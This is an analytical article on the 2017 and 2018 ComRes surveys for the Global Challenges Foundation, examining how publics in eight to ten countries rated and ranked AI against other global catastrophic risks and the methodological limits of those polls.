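# The Global Challenges Foundation surveys of attitudes to global risk, 2017 and 2018

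## Who ran the surveys, whom they asked and what they asked

The British polling firm ComRes ran the Global Challenges Foundation's two international surveys of attitudes to global risk, in the spring of 2017 and the spring of 2018. The foundation, a non-profit organisation in Stockholm, paid for them. The surveys covered global catastrophic risk, defined in the 2017 questionnaire as a hypothetical future event that could affect at least 10% of the world's population. That year, ComRes asked the public in eight countries about seven such risks, including artificial intelligence that becomes superhuman and acts on its own. The 2017 poll is therefore an early measure, taken more than five years before ChatGPT, of how people saw AI as a possible catastrophe.

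AI was a small part of the surveys. About half of the 2017 questionnaire was about who should respond to global risks, a focus that follows from the foundation's aims.

### The foundation and its aims

Laszlo Szombatfalvy, a Swedish financial analyst, set up the Global Challenges Foundation in 2012. According to the foundation's *Laszlo Szombatfalvy, founder and history*, he worked as a professional illusionist in Hungary, fled to Sweden in 1956 and later did so well on the stock market that he became a full-time broker.

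His foundation wants to change global governance, the arrangements through which states make decisions together. The Global Challenges Foundation's *12 Risks with infinite impact*, a report on extreme threats including AI, explains why. The foundation was most concerned about climate change, other environmental damage and political violence, and about how these connect with poverty and rapid population growth. It wrote that such problems "appear insurmountable without an international body with decision-making mandate". In 2016 it launched the New Shape Prize, a US$5 million competition for new ways of making decisions about catastrophic risks. The foundation's *Library* describes it as the largest social sciences competition in the world.

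So the foundation already had answers in mind to some of the questions it was paying to ask. The poll still has some value, but the foundation's views are a reason to read the wording closely. They also help explain the list of risks, since four of the seven (climate change, other environmental damage, political violence and population growth) are the foundation's own stated concerns.

ComRes released the results on 24 May 2017, while the prize was still open for entries. The foundation then used them to campaign. In China Daily's *Worried citizens to world leaders* (2017), Mats Andersson, the foundation's vice-chairman, told leaders that citizens were "yearning for them to collaborate". Neither that article nor the summary in ComRes' *Global Challenges Foundation Global Risks Survey* (2017) mentions AI.

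The Global Challenges Foundation has commissioned four surveys. The polling firm TNS ran the first, *The Pulse of International Sentiment* (2014), which covered climate change, poverty and armed conflict in nine countries. ComRes ran the next two. The foundation's *Attitudes to Global Risk and Governance Models* (2017) names ComRes as its partner, and Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for global democracy, reported that ComRes also carried out the 2018 follow-up. The Swedish firm Novus ran only the fourth, *Global Catastrophic Risks and International Collaboration* (2020), though it sometimes gets the credit for the ComRes polls too. The 2018 and 2020 polls are easy to confuse because, as Pernilla Hansson notes in *Survey shows the general public is ready for discussions about population*, both surveyed about 1,000 people in each of the same ten countries.

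### The samples

In 2017 ComRes surveyed 8,101 adults aged 18 to 64 online between 27 April and 10 May. They lived in Australia, Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US, with between 1,000 and 1,038 people in each country. In 2018 the pollsters added Russia and Sweden and surveyed 10,030 adults in the same age range online between 16 and 27 April, according to the research company Savanta (2018), whose website now carries ComRes's polls. The public relations firm Weber Shandwick commissioned the 2018 survey on the foundation's behalf.

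ComRes weighted both samples by age, gender and region, which means it adjusted how much each person's answers counted until the sample matched the country's population on those traits. *Global Challenges Foundation* (2017), which contains ComRes' full results, shows that the Australian sample included 141 people aged 18 to 24, when a sample that matched the population would have had 150. Each of their answers therefore counted, on average, as 150/141, or about 1.06, of an answer. Australians aged 55 to 64 were slightly overrepresented (180 against a target of 170), so each of their answers counted as about 0.94. These corrections were small because the raw sample was already close to the population on all three traits.

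ComRes recorded respondents' education but did not weight the results by it. It classed 89% of its Indian respondents as highly educated, a far higher share than in the Indian population, which affects comparisons between countries.

Weighting also cannot make up for leaving whole groups out. Both polls excluded everyone over 64, a large part of the electorate in Germany or the UK, and everyone without internet access. In the richer countries in 2017, the lack of internet access excluded only a modest share of working-age people. In India most adults were offline, so the Indian results describe an online, well-educated minority. Even among people with internet access, those who fill in online surveys may differ from those who don't in ways that age, gender and region don't capture.

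The usual margin of error for a truly random sample of 1,000 is about 3 percentage points either way. ComRes tested its country differences for statistical significance at the 95% level, which accounts for this kind of chance variation but not for the omission of people who had no chance of being selected. The 3 points are therefore best treated as a minimum.

ComRes combined the countries' results without adjusting for population, which affects every headline number. Australia, with about 25 million people, counts for roughly as much as India, with more than 1.3 billion, so a result for all eight countries together (a pooled figure) is in effect a plain average of eight national results. The pooled figures don't represent the opinion of the eight countries' combined population, which China Daily pointed out is half of the world's. For example, the pooled figure for support for a new supranational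 organisation is 71%. Weighting each country by its population would raise it to roughly 78%, because China and India have more than three quarters of the people and were the two most supportive countries.

### Security, population and the seven risks

The 2017 questionnaire had thirteen questions, apart from those on personal details. ComRes first asked whether the world was more or less secure than two years earlier "when it comes to global risks". Across the eight countries, 61% said it was less secure, including 27% who chose "much more insecure", and 18% said it was more secure. ComRes then told respondents that the United Nations expected the world's population to grow from 7.5 billion to 11.2 billion by 2100, and asked whether the consequences for humankind would be good or bad. 64% said they would be bad.

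By the time respondents reached the list of catastrophic risks, then, they had already spent two questions thinking about insecurity and overcrowding. The list had seven entries:

- climate change, with rising seas and melting icecaps as examples
- other large-scale environmental damage, such as pollution of water, air and land
- politically motivated violence and conflict that escalates into war
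- the use of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- natural epidemics and pandemics, with Zika and Ebola as examples
- the rise of artificial intelligence
- population growth

The AI entry starts with "The rise of Artificial Intelligence, that could gain superhuman knowledge" and adds that such an AI could "make independent decisions which might become threats to humanity". This is a specific and rather speculative scenario, and it doesn't mention AI taking jobs, spreading false news or steering weapons. It is also the only entry that explicitly describes a threat to humanity. The entry "Population growth" is just those two words, so respondents had to work out the danger for themselves.

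ComRes asked about the list twice, in two quite different ways.

In the first question, the rating question, respondents saw the definition of a global catastrophic risk and marked how far they agreed that each of the seven risks "could be considered" one. They could strongly agree, tend to agree, tend to disagree, strongly disagree or choose "don't know", but there was no neutral option. They rated each risk separately, so they could agree with all seven or none.

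The rating question was easy to agree with. ComRes introduced the list as events and threats that "have been identified as global catastrophic risks", which suggested the expected answer. The phrase "could be considered" set a low bar, as did "affect", which covers anything from a cough to death; air pollution already affects far more than a tenth of humanity. A high score on this question is therefore compatible with fairly mild concern.

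The second was the ranking question, in which respondents ordered the same seven risks from the one needing the most urgent response to the one needing the least. They had to rank all seven, without ties, and could not answer "don't know". ComRes summarised the answers mainly by the top-three share, the percentage of respondents who put a risk first, second or third.

Each person ranks three risks in their top three, so the seven top-three shares must add up to 300%. If people had ordered the list at random, each risk would have been in the top three for about 43% of respondents (3/7). One risk can gain only if another loses, so a low top-three share doesn't mean that people dismissed a risk. They may have thought it serious and still have wanted governments to deal with nuclear weapons first. The ranking also doesn't measure how worried people were, since someone who feared all seven risks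 and someone who feared none would both have had to rank them.

### Sacrifice and institutions

After the questions about risks, ComRes asked whether the Earth's natural resources could give everyone the standard of living of industrialised countries with today's technology. Most people (59%) said no, and 37% said yes. ComRes then asked whether "we" should try to prevent climate catastrophes that might be decades or centuries away, even if doing so considerably lowered present living standards. In total, 88% were in favour, 53% of them definitely and the rest "maybe".

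The foundation cared most about the remaining questions. ComRes asked whether the present system of nearly 200 sovereign states could make the decisions that global risks require, and 54% thought it could, while 40% did not. It also asked how confident people were that each of six kinds of institution could respond effectively. The United Nations ranked highest, with 60% confident, compared with 46% for national governments, 37% for businesses and 36% for state or provincial governments. When asked who should be doing more, 76% chose national governments and 69% chose the UN.

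Respondents trusted the UN more than the alternatives, but 85% thought it needed reform to deal better with global risks, while 7% disagreed.

ComRes then asked the question closest to the foundation's purpose, which was whether there should be a new supranational organisation with the power to make enforceable decisions on global risks. It described a supranational organisation as an international body of member countries that leaves national governments in place but puts global interests above those of nation-states, and gave the European Union, NATO and the UN as examples. Overall, 71% said yes, with support ranging from 62% in Germany to 84% in India.

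Most of that 71% was tentative support, with 31% answering "yes, definitely" and 40% "yes, maybe". The question also came after ten others about catastrophes and the institutions that might handle them, which may have made respondents more receptive to a new institution. When ComRes asked them a little later to choose between two statements about sovereignty, 59% were willing for their country to give up some if that could help, 26% were not, and 15% didn't know. Nearly a quarter of those who wanted the new organisation refused to give up any sovereignty for it, though it is hard to see how it could enforce decisions on countries that had given up none.

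Support for a new organisation was higher among people who considered the current system capable (79%) than among those who considered it incapable (67%), the opposite of what one would expect. Differences between countries probably explain part of this, since respondents in India and China had both the most faith in the existing system and the most enthusiasm for a new body. But the same pattern would appear if some respondents had an agreement tendency, a habit of agreeing with survey statements whatever their content, because they would say "yes" to both the existing system and a new organisation. This habit could also inflate answers to the rating question, where respondents can always agree, but it would affect a ranking much less.

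The last question was whether respondents thought of themselves as global citizens, in addition to being citizens of their own country. Three quarters did, and in India the figure was 93%.

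## How people rated and ranked AI in 2017

In the 2017 poll, 53% of respondents agreed that AI could be considered a global catastrophic risk, and 47% ranked it as the least urgent of the seven risks. The same 8,101 people answered both questions, one straight after the other. It would be wrong to conclude from the rating alone that most people feared AI in 2017, or from the ranking alone that hardly anyone took it seriously.

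### The pooled results

On the rating question, 18% strongly agreed about AI, 35% tended to agree, 30% tended to disagree, 12% strongly disagreed and 5% didn't know. ComRes scored these answers from 4 ("strongly agree") to 1 ("strongly disagree"). AI averaged 2.6, just above the midpoint of 2.5, while every other risk averaged at least 3.1.

The table shows the two questions side by side. The bottom row shows what the results would be if everyone had ordered the list at random.

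| Risk | Strongly agree | Agree (total) | Ranked first | Top-three share | Ranked last | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other environmental damage | 44% | 86% | 6% | 40% | 8% | 4.0 |
| Political violence and war | 46% | 86% | 21% | 57% | 6% | 3.3 |
| Climate change | 48% | 84% | 20% | 56% | 5% | 3.3 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 50% | 83% | 28% | 62% | 5% | 3.1 |
| Population growth | 35% | 80% | 13% | 32% | 21% | 4.5 |
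| Epidemics and pandemics | 30% | 77% | 8% | 37% | 8% | 4.1 |
| Artificial intelligence | 18% | 53% | 4% | 16% | 47% | 5.6 |
| *Random ordering* | – | – | 14% | 43% | 14% | 4.0 |

AI came last on every measure, usually by a wide margin. Agreement was 24 points lower than for epidemics, the next lowest. The share of respondents who ranked AI in the top three was 16%, well under half of what chance would produce. Its average position was 5.6, compared with 4 for a random ordering of seven items. About two thirds of respondents ranked it sixth or seventh, including 19% who ranked it sixth.

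Respondents also held their opinions about AI rather weakly. About 65% chose one of the two "tend to" answers, compared with 42% for weapons of mass destruction. The share for epidemics was close, at 62%, but most respondents gave an agreeing answer about epidemics, while they split almost evenly between agreeing and disagreeing on AI.

The survey's headline number is a top-three share. ComRes' summary describes weapons of mass destruction as the risk "needing the most urgent response (62%)", and China Daily repeated the figure in similar words. Only 28% of people put these weapons first, and another 34% put them second or third, but most readers would take the wording to mean that 62% put them first. The same summary gives 57% for political violence and 56% for climate change. The three figures add up to 175%, so they can't be shares of people who each chose one risk. For AI, the same misreading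 would give 16% as the share who put it first, when the actual share was 4%.

### Why both results can hold

Respondents could agree with all seven entries on the rating question, but in the ranking they could move AI up only by moving another risk down. Someone who strongly agreed with all seven still had to put one last, and might well have ranked a technology that didn't exist yet below existing nuclear weapons.

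At least 2,991 respondents agreed that AI could be considered a catastrophic risk but named three other risks as more urgent. ComRes counted 4,257 people who agreed about AI and 1,266 who ranked it in their top three, so even if all 1,266 had also agreed, 70% of those who agreed left it out of their top three. It is less clear how many people agreed about AI and also ranked it last. Those who agreed and those who ranked it last add up to slightly less than the whole sample, so the two groups could have had no overlap, though this is very unlikely.

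The questions also differed in that rating was about whether a risk belonged in a category, while ranking was about how urgently it needed a response. A respondent could consistently believe that superhuman AI could be catastrophic but rank it last because they thought it was decades away. Distance in time probably doesn't fully explain the ranking, though, since 88% of the same respondents supported trying to prevent climate catastrophes that might be decades or centuries away. They may have found those catastrophes more believable.

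ComRes changed both the subject and the format of the question, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from each. Research on survey methods suggests that format matters. In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) asked Americans about ten policies and randomly varied the answer format. Some people stated how strongly they favoured or opposed each policy, one at a time. Others had 100 credits to buy votes for or against the policies. One vote on a policy cost 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9, so buying more votes on one policy left less to spend on the rest.

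The researchers then gave respondents a chance to act, for example by donating to a campaign group or writing to a senator. Ordinary ratings predicted fairly well who would act, but the budget predicted this better. Cavaillé and colleagues argue that when people rate issues one by one, they give up nothing by claiming to care a great deal about all of them.

This is a reason to trust the ranking more as a guide to what people wanted governments to deal with. The ranking still doesn't show how much they cared, because ComRes recorded only the order, whereas the credits could record how strong a preference was.

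Alwin and Krosnick, in *The measurement of values in surveys*, found that ratings and rankings put values in a similar order overall, using 1980 data from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study. The ComRes results fit this only loosely. AI came last by both methods, but other environmental damage had the highest agreement and only 6% ranked it first. Strong agreement matched the rankings much better. Sorting the risks by the share who strongly agreed gives the same order as sorting them by the share who ranked them in their top three, except that two pairs of neighbours are swapped. By that standard, the 18% who strongly agreed about AI is a more informative figure than the 53% who agreed at all.

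Experts' answers can shift in a similar way. In the study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 AI experts rated the severity of risks and chose the three, out of 24, that concerned them most. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked 20th for severity but 8th among the top concerns. The two rankings aren't fully comparable, because the experts rated severity only in their own fields but chose their top concerns from the whole list.

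Ranking takes effort, and some people don't make it. Atsusaka and Kim (2025), in *Addressing Measurement Errors in Ranking Questions for the Social Sciences*, asked 1,082 American adults to rank four sources of their identity, such as religion and political party. They estimated that about 30% answered at random. If a pollster shuffles the list for each respondent, random answers pull every result towards what chance would give.

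Carelessness is a poor explanation for AI's low ranking in the ComRes poll. Random answers would have pulled AI's top-three share up, towards 43%. If one respondent in five had answered at random, the published totals would mean that only 9% of the rest put AI in their top three and 55% put it last. And if ComRes showed everybody the list in the order its tables use, people who left it untouched would have put AI sixth and population growth last.

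### How the wording may have affected the answers

The rating question's leading preface and agree-or-disagree format probably both raised agreement. Because people tend to agree with statements put to them, the American polling organisation Pew Research Center's guide *Writing Survey Questions* recommends offering a choice between two opposing statements instead. The preface applied to all seven risks, however, so it is unlikely to have changed their order much.

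The vague word "affect" probably also raised agreement. The foundation had published a stricter definition a year earlier in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016), which covered events that would kill about a tenth of the world's population or have a comparable impact. ScienceAlert quoted that definition in its coverage. With 7.5 billion people alive, it means about 750 million deaths or something similarly bad. Under the survey's wording, far milder harm to as many people would count. This may be why so many people agreed about pollution and so few ranked it first. How much the loose definition raised agreement about AI is harder to judge, because the AI entry came with its own description of what might go wrong.

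That entry combined the claims that AI is on the rise, that it could gain superhuman knowledge, that it could make independent decisions, and that these decisions might threaten humanity. Pew advises against asking about more than one thing at once, because the answers are hard to interpret. A respondent who worried about autonomous weapons but thought superhuman AI was science fiction had no obvious answer. Some people like this will have disagreed, which would make the 53% an underestimate of concern about AI in general.

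The entry's wording could just as easily have raised agreement. It contained the phrase "threats to humanity", and it is hard to deny that a threat to humanity could be a global catastrophe. The words "could" and "might" also made agreement easier, because respondents only had to accept that such an outcome was possible. Some of the 53% may have agreed that a superhuman AI that threatened humanity would be dangerous, without expecting anyone to build one.

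Effects of this kind can be large. In one Pew Research Center survey, 51% of Americans favoured letting doctors "give terminally ill patients the means to end their lives", but only 44% favoured letting them "assist terminally ill patients in committing suicide". In another, support for invading Iraq fell from 68% to 43% when the question mentioned thousands of American casualties. A 7-point effect, like the first, would be enough to turn the 53% for AI into a minority, but lifting AI out of last place would take an effect about as large as the one in the Iraq question.

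Prompting also affects survey answers. After the 2008 presidential election, 58% of Americans chose the economy as the issue that had mattered most to their vote when Pew offered it on a list, but only 35% named it when they had to answer in their own words. ComRes named AI and asked people to judge it, so its results don't measure how many would have thought of AI unprompted. In 2017 that number may well have been small.

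ComRes gave everyone the same wording, so the effect of that wording can't be measured in the usual way, by randomly splitting the sample, giving each half a different version and comparing the answers. The ranking doesn't help either, since it repeated the AI entry word for word.

Respondents could also agree without being worried. CleanTechnica's *Global Attitudes To Climate Change Risks Show Increasing Concern* (2017) took the survey to mean that most people were worried about a climate catastrophe. That reading is fairly safe for climate change, because 48% strongly agreed and most people also put it in their top three. Inferring concern from agreement would be much less safe for AI.

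### Who was more likely to agree

Agreement about AI differed little by sex (54% of women and 51% of men) or education (50% to 54% across the three levels). The table below shows the larger gaps between groups.

| Group | Agree about AI | Top-three share | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 24 | 57% | 16% | 43% |
| Aged 55 to 64 | 51% | 12% | 51% |
| World more secure than two years ago | 64% | 24% | 33% |
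| About the same | 46% | 17% | 45% |
| World less secure | 51% | 12% | 52% |
| For a new supranational organisation | 57% | 16% | 46% |
| Against one | 43% | 14% | 51% |
| Global citizen | 54% | 15% | 48% |
| Not a global citizen | 47% | 18% | 45% |

These groups combine people from all eight countries in different proportions, so a difference between groups may reflect a difference between countries. Indians, for example, agreed about AI more than anyone else, and they made up 24% of the people who thought the world had become more secure but 10% of those who thought it had become less secure. That alone would make the first group look more worried about AI, even if people's views on security were unrelated to their views on AI.

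Assuming that everyone agreed at their country's average rate gives an estimate of how much of each gap comes from the mix of countries. The mix accounts for about 2 of the 5 points between the youngest and the oldest, about 2 of the 12 points (before rounding) between the two security groups, and only about 1 of the 13 points between supporters and opponents of a new organisation. The larger gaps are therefore mostly not due to the country mix, though ComRes' pooled tables don't show whether they hold within each country.

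The gap between supporters and opponents of a new organisation probably has little to do with AI. Supporters were more likely to agree about every one of the seven risks, and in the ranking the difference over AI shrinks to about 2 points. People who considered themselves global citizens were more likely than others to agree about AI but less likely to put it in their top three, perhaps because far more of them (59% against 43%) gave one of those places to climate change. The age difference is more consistent, as younger people were both more likely to agree about AI and ranked it higher. They were less likely than older people to agree about war and weapons of mass destruction, so they weren't just agreeing with everything.

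The oddest result came from people who thought the world had become more secure. As one would expect, they were less likely to agree about six of the seven risks than people who thought the world less secure. AI was the only exception, and they also ranked it higher. They may have been optimists who saw old dangers fading and new technology advancing quickly; 47% of them expected population growth to be good for humankind, compared with 5% of those who felt less secure. But their ratings also varied unusually little, with only 18 points between the highest and lowest, compared with about 40 in the less secure group. Inattentive respondents would produce the same pattern by rating every risk similarly and then ranking them haphazardly, which would make AI look like a bigger concern on both questions.

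## How countries differed on AI in 2017

In the 2017 poll, 68% of respondents in India agreed that AI could be considered a global catastrophic risk, compared with 46% to 58% in the other seven countries. The countries differed much less on the ranking question, and their order was different.

| Country | Strongly agree | Agree (total) | Disagree (total) | Top-three share | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
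| India | 26% | 68% | 28% | 20% | 39% |
| Brazil | 22% | 58% | 39% | 12% | 47% |
| South Africa | 24% | 58% | 38% | 16% | 47% |
| Australia | 14% | 48% | 43% | 14% | 53% |
| China | 10% | 48% | 48% | 12% | 47% |
| UK | 14% | 48% | 44% | 17% | 48% |
| Germany | 14% | 46% | 49% | 16% | 49% |
| US | 18% | 46% | 49% | 18% | 46% |

In all eight countries, AI had the lowest agreement of the seven risks, and more people ranked it last than ranked any other risk last. Clear majorities agreed about AI in India, Brazil and South Africa. The other five countries were split almost evenly, with slightly more people disagreeing than agreeing in Germany and the US.

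Brazil is the clearest example of how much the choice of question matters. Agreement there was 12 points higher than in the US, but only 12% of Brazilians put AI in their top three, about the same as in China and 6 points lower than in the US. The two results could support opposite conclusions about whether Brazilians or Americans worried more about AI. Excluding India, countries with higher agreement didn't tend to rank AI higher.

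What else people feared partly explains the differences. Only 48% of Americans put climate change in their top three risks and 34% put other environmental damage there, compared with 56% and 40% of the whole sample, which left more room for AI. In India, only 38% put war in their top three, compared with 57% overall. The survey's entry on epidemics mentioned Zika, which had spread through Brazil in 2015 and 2016, and 49% of Brazilians strongly agreed about that entry, the highest share in any country surveyed.

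### Which differences are larger than chance

Some of these differences are small enough to be accidents of who happened to answer. The usual check compares the difference between two percentages with its margin of error, which at the 95% level is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of respondents. For agreement in India (68.4% of 1,013 people) and the US (46.1% of 1,000), the margin is 4.2 points. The difference is 22 points, more than five times as large, so chance is not a credible explanation. For China (48.1% of 1,031) and the US, the margin is 4.3 points and the difference only 2. The poll gives no reason to think that Chinese and American respondents differed on this question.

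ComRes ran a similar test on every pair of countries. Agreement in India was significantly higher than in each of the other seven, and agreement in Brazil and South Africa was significantly higher than in the remaining five. Those five did not differ significantly from one another, so their order in the table means little.

The top-three shares are closer together. India's 20% is significantly higher than the share in every country except the US, but its leads over Germany, South Africa and the UK are only 3 to 4 points, barely outside the margin of error. With eight countries there are 28 pairs to compare, so at the 95% level one or two pairs would appear to differ by chance even if all the countries were identical. The evidence for low shares in Brazil and China is stronger, since they are significantly below those in five of the other six countries.

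All these margins assume random sampling, which online panels don't provide, so they understate the true uncertainty.

### Whether some countries simply agree more

Differences between countries that are much larger than chance would produce can still come from how people answer surveys. People in some countries are more inclined than others to agree with survey statements, regardless of content. *Individual and culture‐level components of survey response styles* (2016), which drew on 55 cultural groups in 33 nations, describes such variation as a substantial threat to cross-cultural survey research.

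In a study of 26 countries, the management researcher Anne-Wil Harzing found this habit less common in northern and western Europe and more common in most of Latin America, with China in between. In her summary, *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017), she adds that Chinese respondents tended to avoid the ends of the scale, while Indians showed the opposite pattern on nearly every measure. The 2017 poll partly fits these findings. Brazilians were more likely than anyone else to agree about the other six risks, and on average 57% of them strongly agreed, compared with 28% in China.

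A rough way to correct for a tendency to agree with everything is to compare AI with the other risks within each country. If Brazilians have this tendency, subtracting their agreement on AI from their average agreement on the other risks should cancel the excess. In Brazil, agreement on the other six risks was 91% for climate change, 93% for other environmental damage, 92% for war, 89% for weapons of mass destruction, 88% for epidemics and 80% for population growth, an average of 89%. Agreement on AI was 58%, 31 points lower.

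The table gives the same calculation for all eight countries, with the gaps worked out before rounding. The last column repeats it using only the people who strongly agreed.

| Country | Average agreement, other six risks | Agreement on AI | Gap | Gap, strong agreement only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 86% | 68% | 18 | 24 |
| South Africa | 87% | 58% | 29 | 29 |
| China | 78% | 48% | 30 | 19 |
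| Brazil | 89% | 58% | 31 | 36 |
| Australia | 81% | 48% | 33 | 24 |
| US | 80% | 46% | 33 | 20 |
| UK | 81% | 48% | 33 | 22 |
| Germany | 80% | 46% | 34 | 23 |

Brazil and South Africa no longer stand out, because their agreement was roughly 10 points above that of the five countries below them on the other risks as well as on AI. India still differs from the rest. The gap between agreement on AI and agreement on the other risks is 18 points in India and 29 to 34 points elsewhere. The choice of comparison risks makes little difference. Without war and weapons of mass destruction, which worried Chinese respondents much less than other respondents, the gap is 19 points in India and 29 to 33 elsewhere.

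The subtraction removes anything that raises all the answers in a country, including genuine worry. South Africans may really have been more afraid of catastrophes in general, AI among them, and subtracting would remove that fear as if it were a habit of agreeing. Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues (2009), in *Rating versus ranking*, warn that adjusting scores afterwards can erase true differences between countries. They also say that the method suits questionnaires covering many different subjects, whereas all the comparison items here were catastrophes.

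It can also remove too little. People who agree with everything raise a score only where they would otherwise have disagreed, and AI had far more room to rise than the other risks. Suppose 80% of a country would agree about a typical risk and 48% about AI, and a fifth of the population starts agreeing with every statement. The typical risk rises to 84% and AI to 58%. The gap shrinks from 32 points to 26, even though nobody's opinion of AI has changed.

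Agreeing out of habit is unlikely to explain all of India's smaller gap. About 44% of Indian respondents would have had to agree with everything to shrink a gap of 32 points, the average elsewhere, to India's 18. In the same poll, ComRes asked whether the Earth's resources could give everyone an industrialised standard of living, and 49% of Indians said yes. If 44% had said yes out of habit, only about 9% of the other Indians could have said yes too, whereas the lowest share in any other country was Germany's 27%. If the other Indians instead said yes as rarely as Germans did, about 30% of the sample could have agreed out of habit. Correcting for that would widen India's gap to about 26 points, still the smallest of the eight countries. This is only a rough check, because it assumes that people who habitually choose "agree" on a scale also habitually answer yes to a yes-or-no question.

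India's sample was also unlikely to produce so much automatic agreement. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of survey items on family and gender roles across Europe, notes that the habit is more common among older and less educated people, and the Indian respondents were neither older nor less educated.

The ranking question is a separate test because ranking removes agreement tendency by definition, as Harzing and colleagues point out in their comparison of the two formats among students in 16 countries. India had the highest share ranking AI in the top three and by far the lowest share ranking it last (39%, against 48% in the other seven countries combined). Careless answers could still explain this result entirely if roughly a fifth to a quarter of Indian respondents answered at random, on top of whatever carelessness there was elsewhere. That is possible, but it can't be checked from the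 published tables.

The Indians in the sample probably did take AI somewhat more seriously than people in other countries, though by less than the 22-point gap with the US suggests. They differed mainly in mild agreement. The share who strongly agreed (26%) was barely above South Africa's 24%, and India's gap in the last column of the table is unremarkable. Indians stood out for how few of them disagreed, at 28% compared with 38% or more in every other country. There is little evidence that Brazilians or South Africans were especially concerned about AI.

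Translation may also have caused some of the differences between countries. Harzing and colleagues cite research in which the word "good" scored 74 for strength in English and its Japanese equivalent scored 91. If the Portuguese, Chinese or German for "tend to agree" was weaker or stronger than the English, the level of agreement in those countries would differ even if opinions were the same. Subtraction should remove some of this effect, because the same answer labels applied to all seven risks. It can't correct for a translation that made the AI entry sound more or less alarming.

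### Whom the samples represented

These corrections cannot make the national samples equally representative. ComRes placed 53% of respondents across all eight countries in its high-education group, but the share ranged from 27% in Germany to 89% in India. It was 41% in the UK, 59% in Brazil and 74% in China. Among Indian respondents, 47% had a postgraduate degree. Comparing India with Germany therefore means comparing a highly educated group with one much closer to a cross-section of the working-age population.

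Weighting by education would probably have changed little in Germany or the UK, because agreement about AI hardly varied with education in the pooled results. It would not have worked in India, where only 77 of the 1,013 respondents were in the low and medium education groups combined, and those 77 would have had to represent most of the country. It would be fairer to compare Indian graduates with American or German ones, but the tables break down the AI answers by education only for all countries together.

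The people missing from the online poll also differed from country to country. They included most adults in India and large parts of the population in China, South Africa and Brazil. Many people who were offline may never have heard of superhuman AI. If asked, they might have answered "don't know" or found the questionnaire's description alarming.

If, for example, 30% of Indian adults had thought like the people in the sample and the other 70% had agreed about AI at the American rate of 46%, agreement in India as a whole would have been about 53%, and most of the country's lead would have disappeared. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the survey did not cover people who were offline.

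### Weighting the countries by population

Weighting the countries by their populations changes the pooled figure of 53% surprisingly little. In 2017 China had about 40% of the eight countries' combined population, India 38% and the other six together 22%, with average agreement among those six, also weighted by population, of about 50%. The calculation is then

0.40 × 48% + 0.38 × 68% + 0.22 × 50% ≈ 56%.

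The top-three share stays at 16%, and the share ranking AI last falls from 47% to 44%.

The result changes so little because, of the two largest countries, India is well above the pooled figure and China is somewhat below it.

The weighted figure is less reliable than the simple one, however, because more than a third of it comes from India, which had the least representative sample. Most of the 1,013 Indian respondents had a university degree. Without India, agreement about AI is 50% if the other seven countries count equally and 49% if they are weighted by population. If agreement in India was the hypothetical 53%, the population-weighted figure for all eight countries is about 50%. Whether a majority agreed about AI in 2017 therefore depends largely on the Indian respondents' answers.

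## The 2018 survey and what other polls found

ComRes polled people about AI again in April 2018, but the summaries of that survey leave out the AI results. Savanta lists AI among the survey's subjects but gives no figure for it. Democracy Without Borders' *Survey on global governance finds continued support for supranational decision-making*, Common Dreams' *Global Survey Reveals Six in Ten People Think World More Dangerous Place* (2018) and *Global risks*, by the population-growth campaign group Population Matters, don't give one either. These accounts don't show how many people agreed that AI could be a global catastrophic risk, how many put it in their top three, or what Russians and Swedes, who were new to the survey, thought of it. These numbers can't be worked out from the other results.

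The table compares the pooled 2018 results given in these accounts with those from 2017 and from the foundation's 2020 poll by Novus. A dash marks a figure the accounts don't give.

| Pooled result | 2017 (8 countries) | 2018 (10 countries) | 2020 (10 countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World less secure than two years ago | 61% | 59% | – |
| Agree: political violence and war | 86% | 88% | – |
| Agree: weapons of mass destruction | 83% | 85% | – |
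| Agree: population growth | 80% | 70% | – |
| Agree: artificial intelligence | 53% | – | – |
| Top three: weapons of mass destruction | 62% | 64% | – |
| Top three: political violence and war | 57% | 61% | – |
| Top three: population growth | 32% | 23% | – |
| UN needs reform | 85% | 82% | 77% |
| For a new supranational organisation | 71% | 69% | 67% |

In 2018 ComRes also asked which risk most justified a new supranational organisation. Weapons of mass destruction came first with 30%, followed by political violence with 20% and climate change with 16% (23% in Sweden). The remaining 34% covers AI, the other risks and anyone who didn't choose, and the summaries don't give separate figures for these.

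### What a comparison with 2017 requires

A difference between the two surveys reflects a change of opinion only if ComRes asked the same question in the same countries. The 2018 survey added Russia and Sweden, which together make up a fifth of the pooled result. If agreement about AI were 10 points higher there than in the original eight countries, the pooled figure would rise by 2 points without anyone changing their mind.

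Population growth is a good example, because agreement that it could be a catastrophic risk fell by 10 points. Chance can't explain a fall of that size, as the margin of error on the difference between two samples this large is only about 1.3 points. Could the two new countries explain it? If agreement in the original eight had stayed at 80%, Russia and Sweden would have had to average 30%:

(8 × 80% + 2 × 30%) / 10 = 70%.

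That is implausibly low. In the 2020 poll, according to Hansson, 52% of Russians agreed about population growth, the lowest share in any of the ten countries. Even if Russia and Sweden had both been at 52% in 2018, the average in the other eight would still have fallen to about 74.5%. So the new countries probably account for less than half of the drop.

The share of people who expected population growth to have bad consequences fell from 64% in 2017 to just over half in 2018. Adding Russia and Sweden to the survey should hardly have changed this figure, since 47% of Russians and 82% of Swedes expected bad consequences in 2020, an average of about 64%. People in the original countries had probably become less worried about population growth, unless ComRes had changed the wording of the question.

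Support for a new supranational organisation fell from 71% to 69%, but the new countries would account for the whole drop if their support averaged 61%. Democracy Without Borders' *Survey* puts Swedish support at 51% in the 2020 results, the lowest of the ten countries. Adding Sweden may therefore explain the entire 2018 decline.

When comparing the two years' results, consistent wording matters as much as surveying the same countries. In 2018 ComRes added questions on which risk most justified a new organisation and whether politicians were doing enough about climate change, neither of which was among the thirteen in ComRes' *Global Risks Survey* (2017). If ComRes also edited the AI entry, which mentioned superhuman knowledge and threats to humanity, the change could have raised or lowered agreement.

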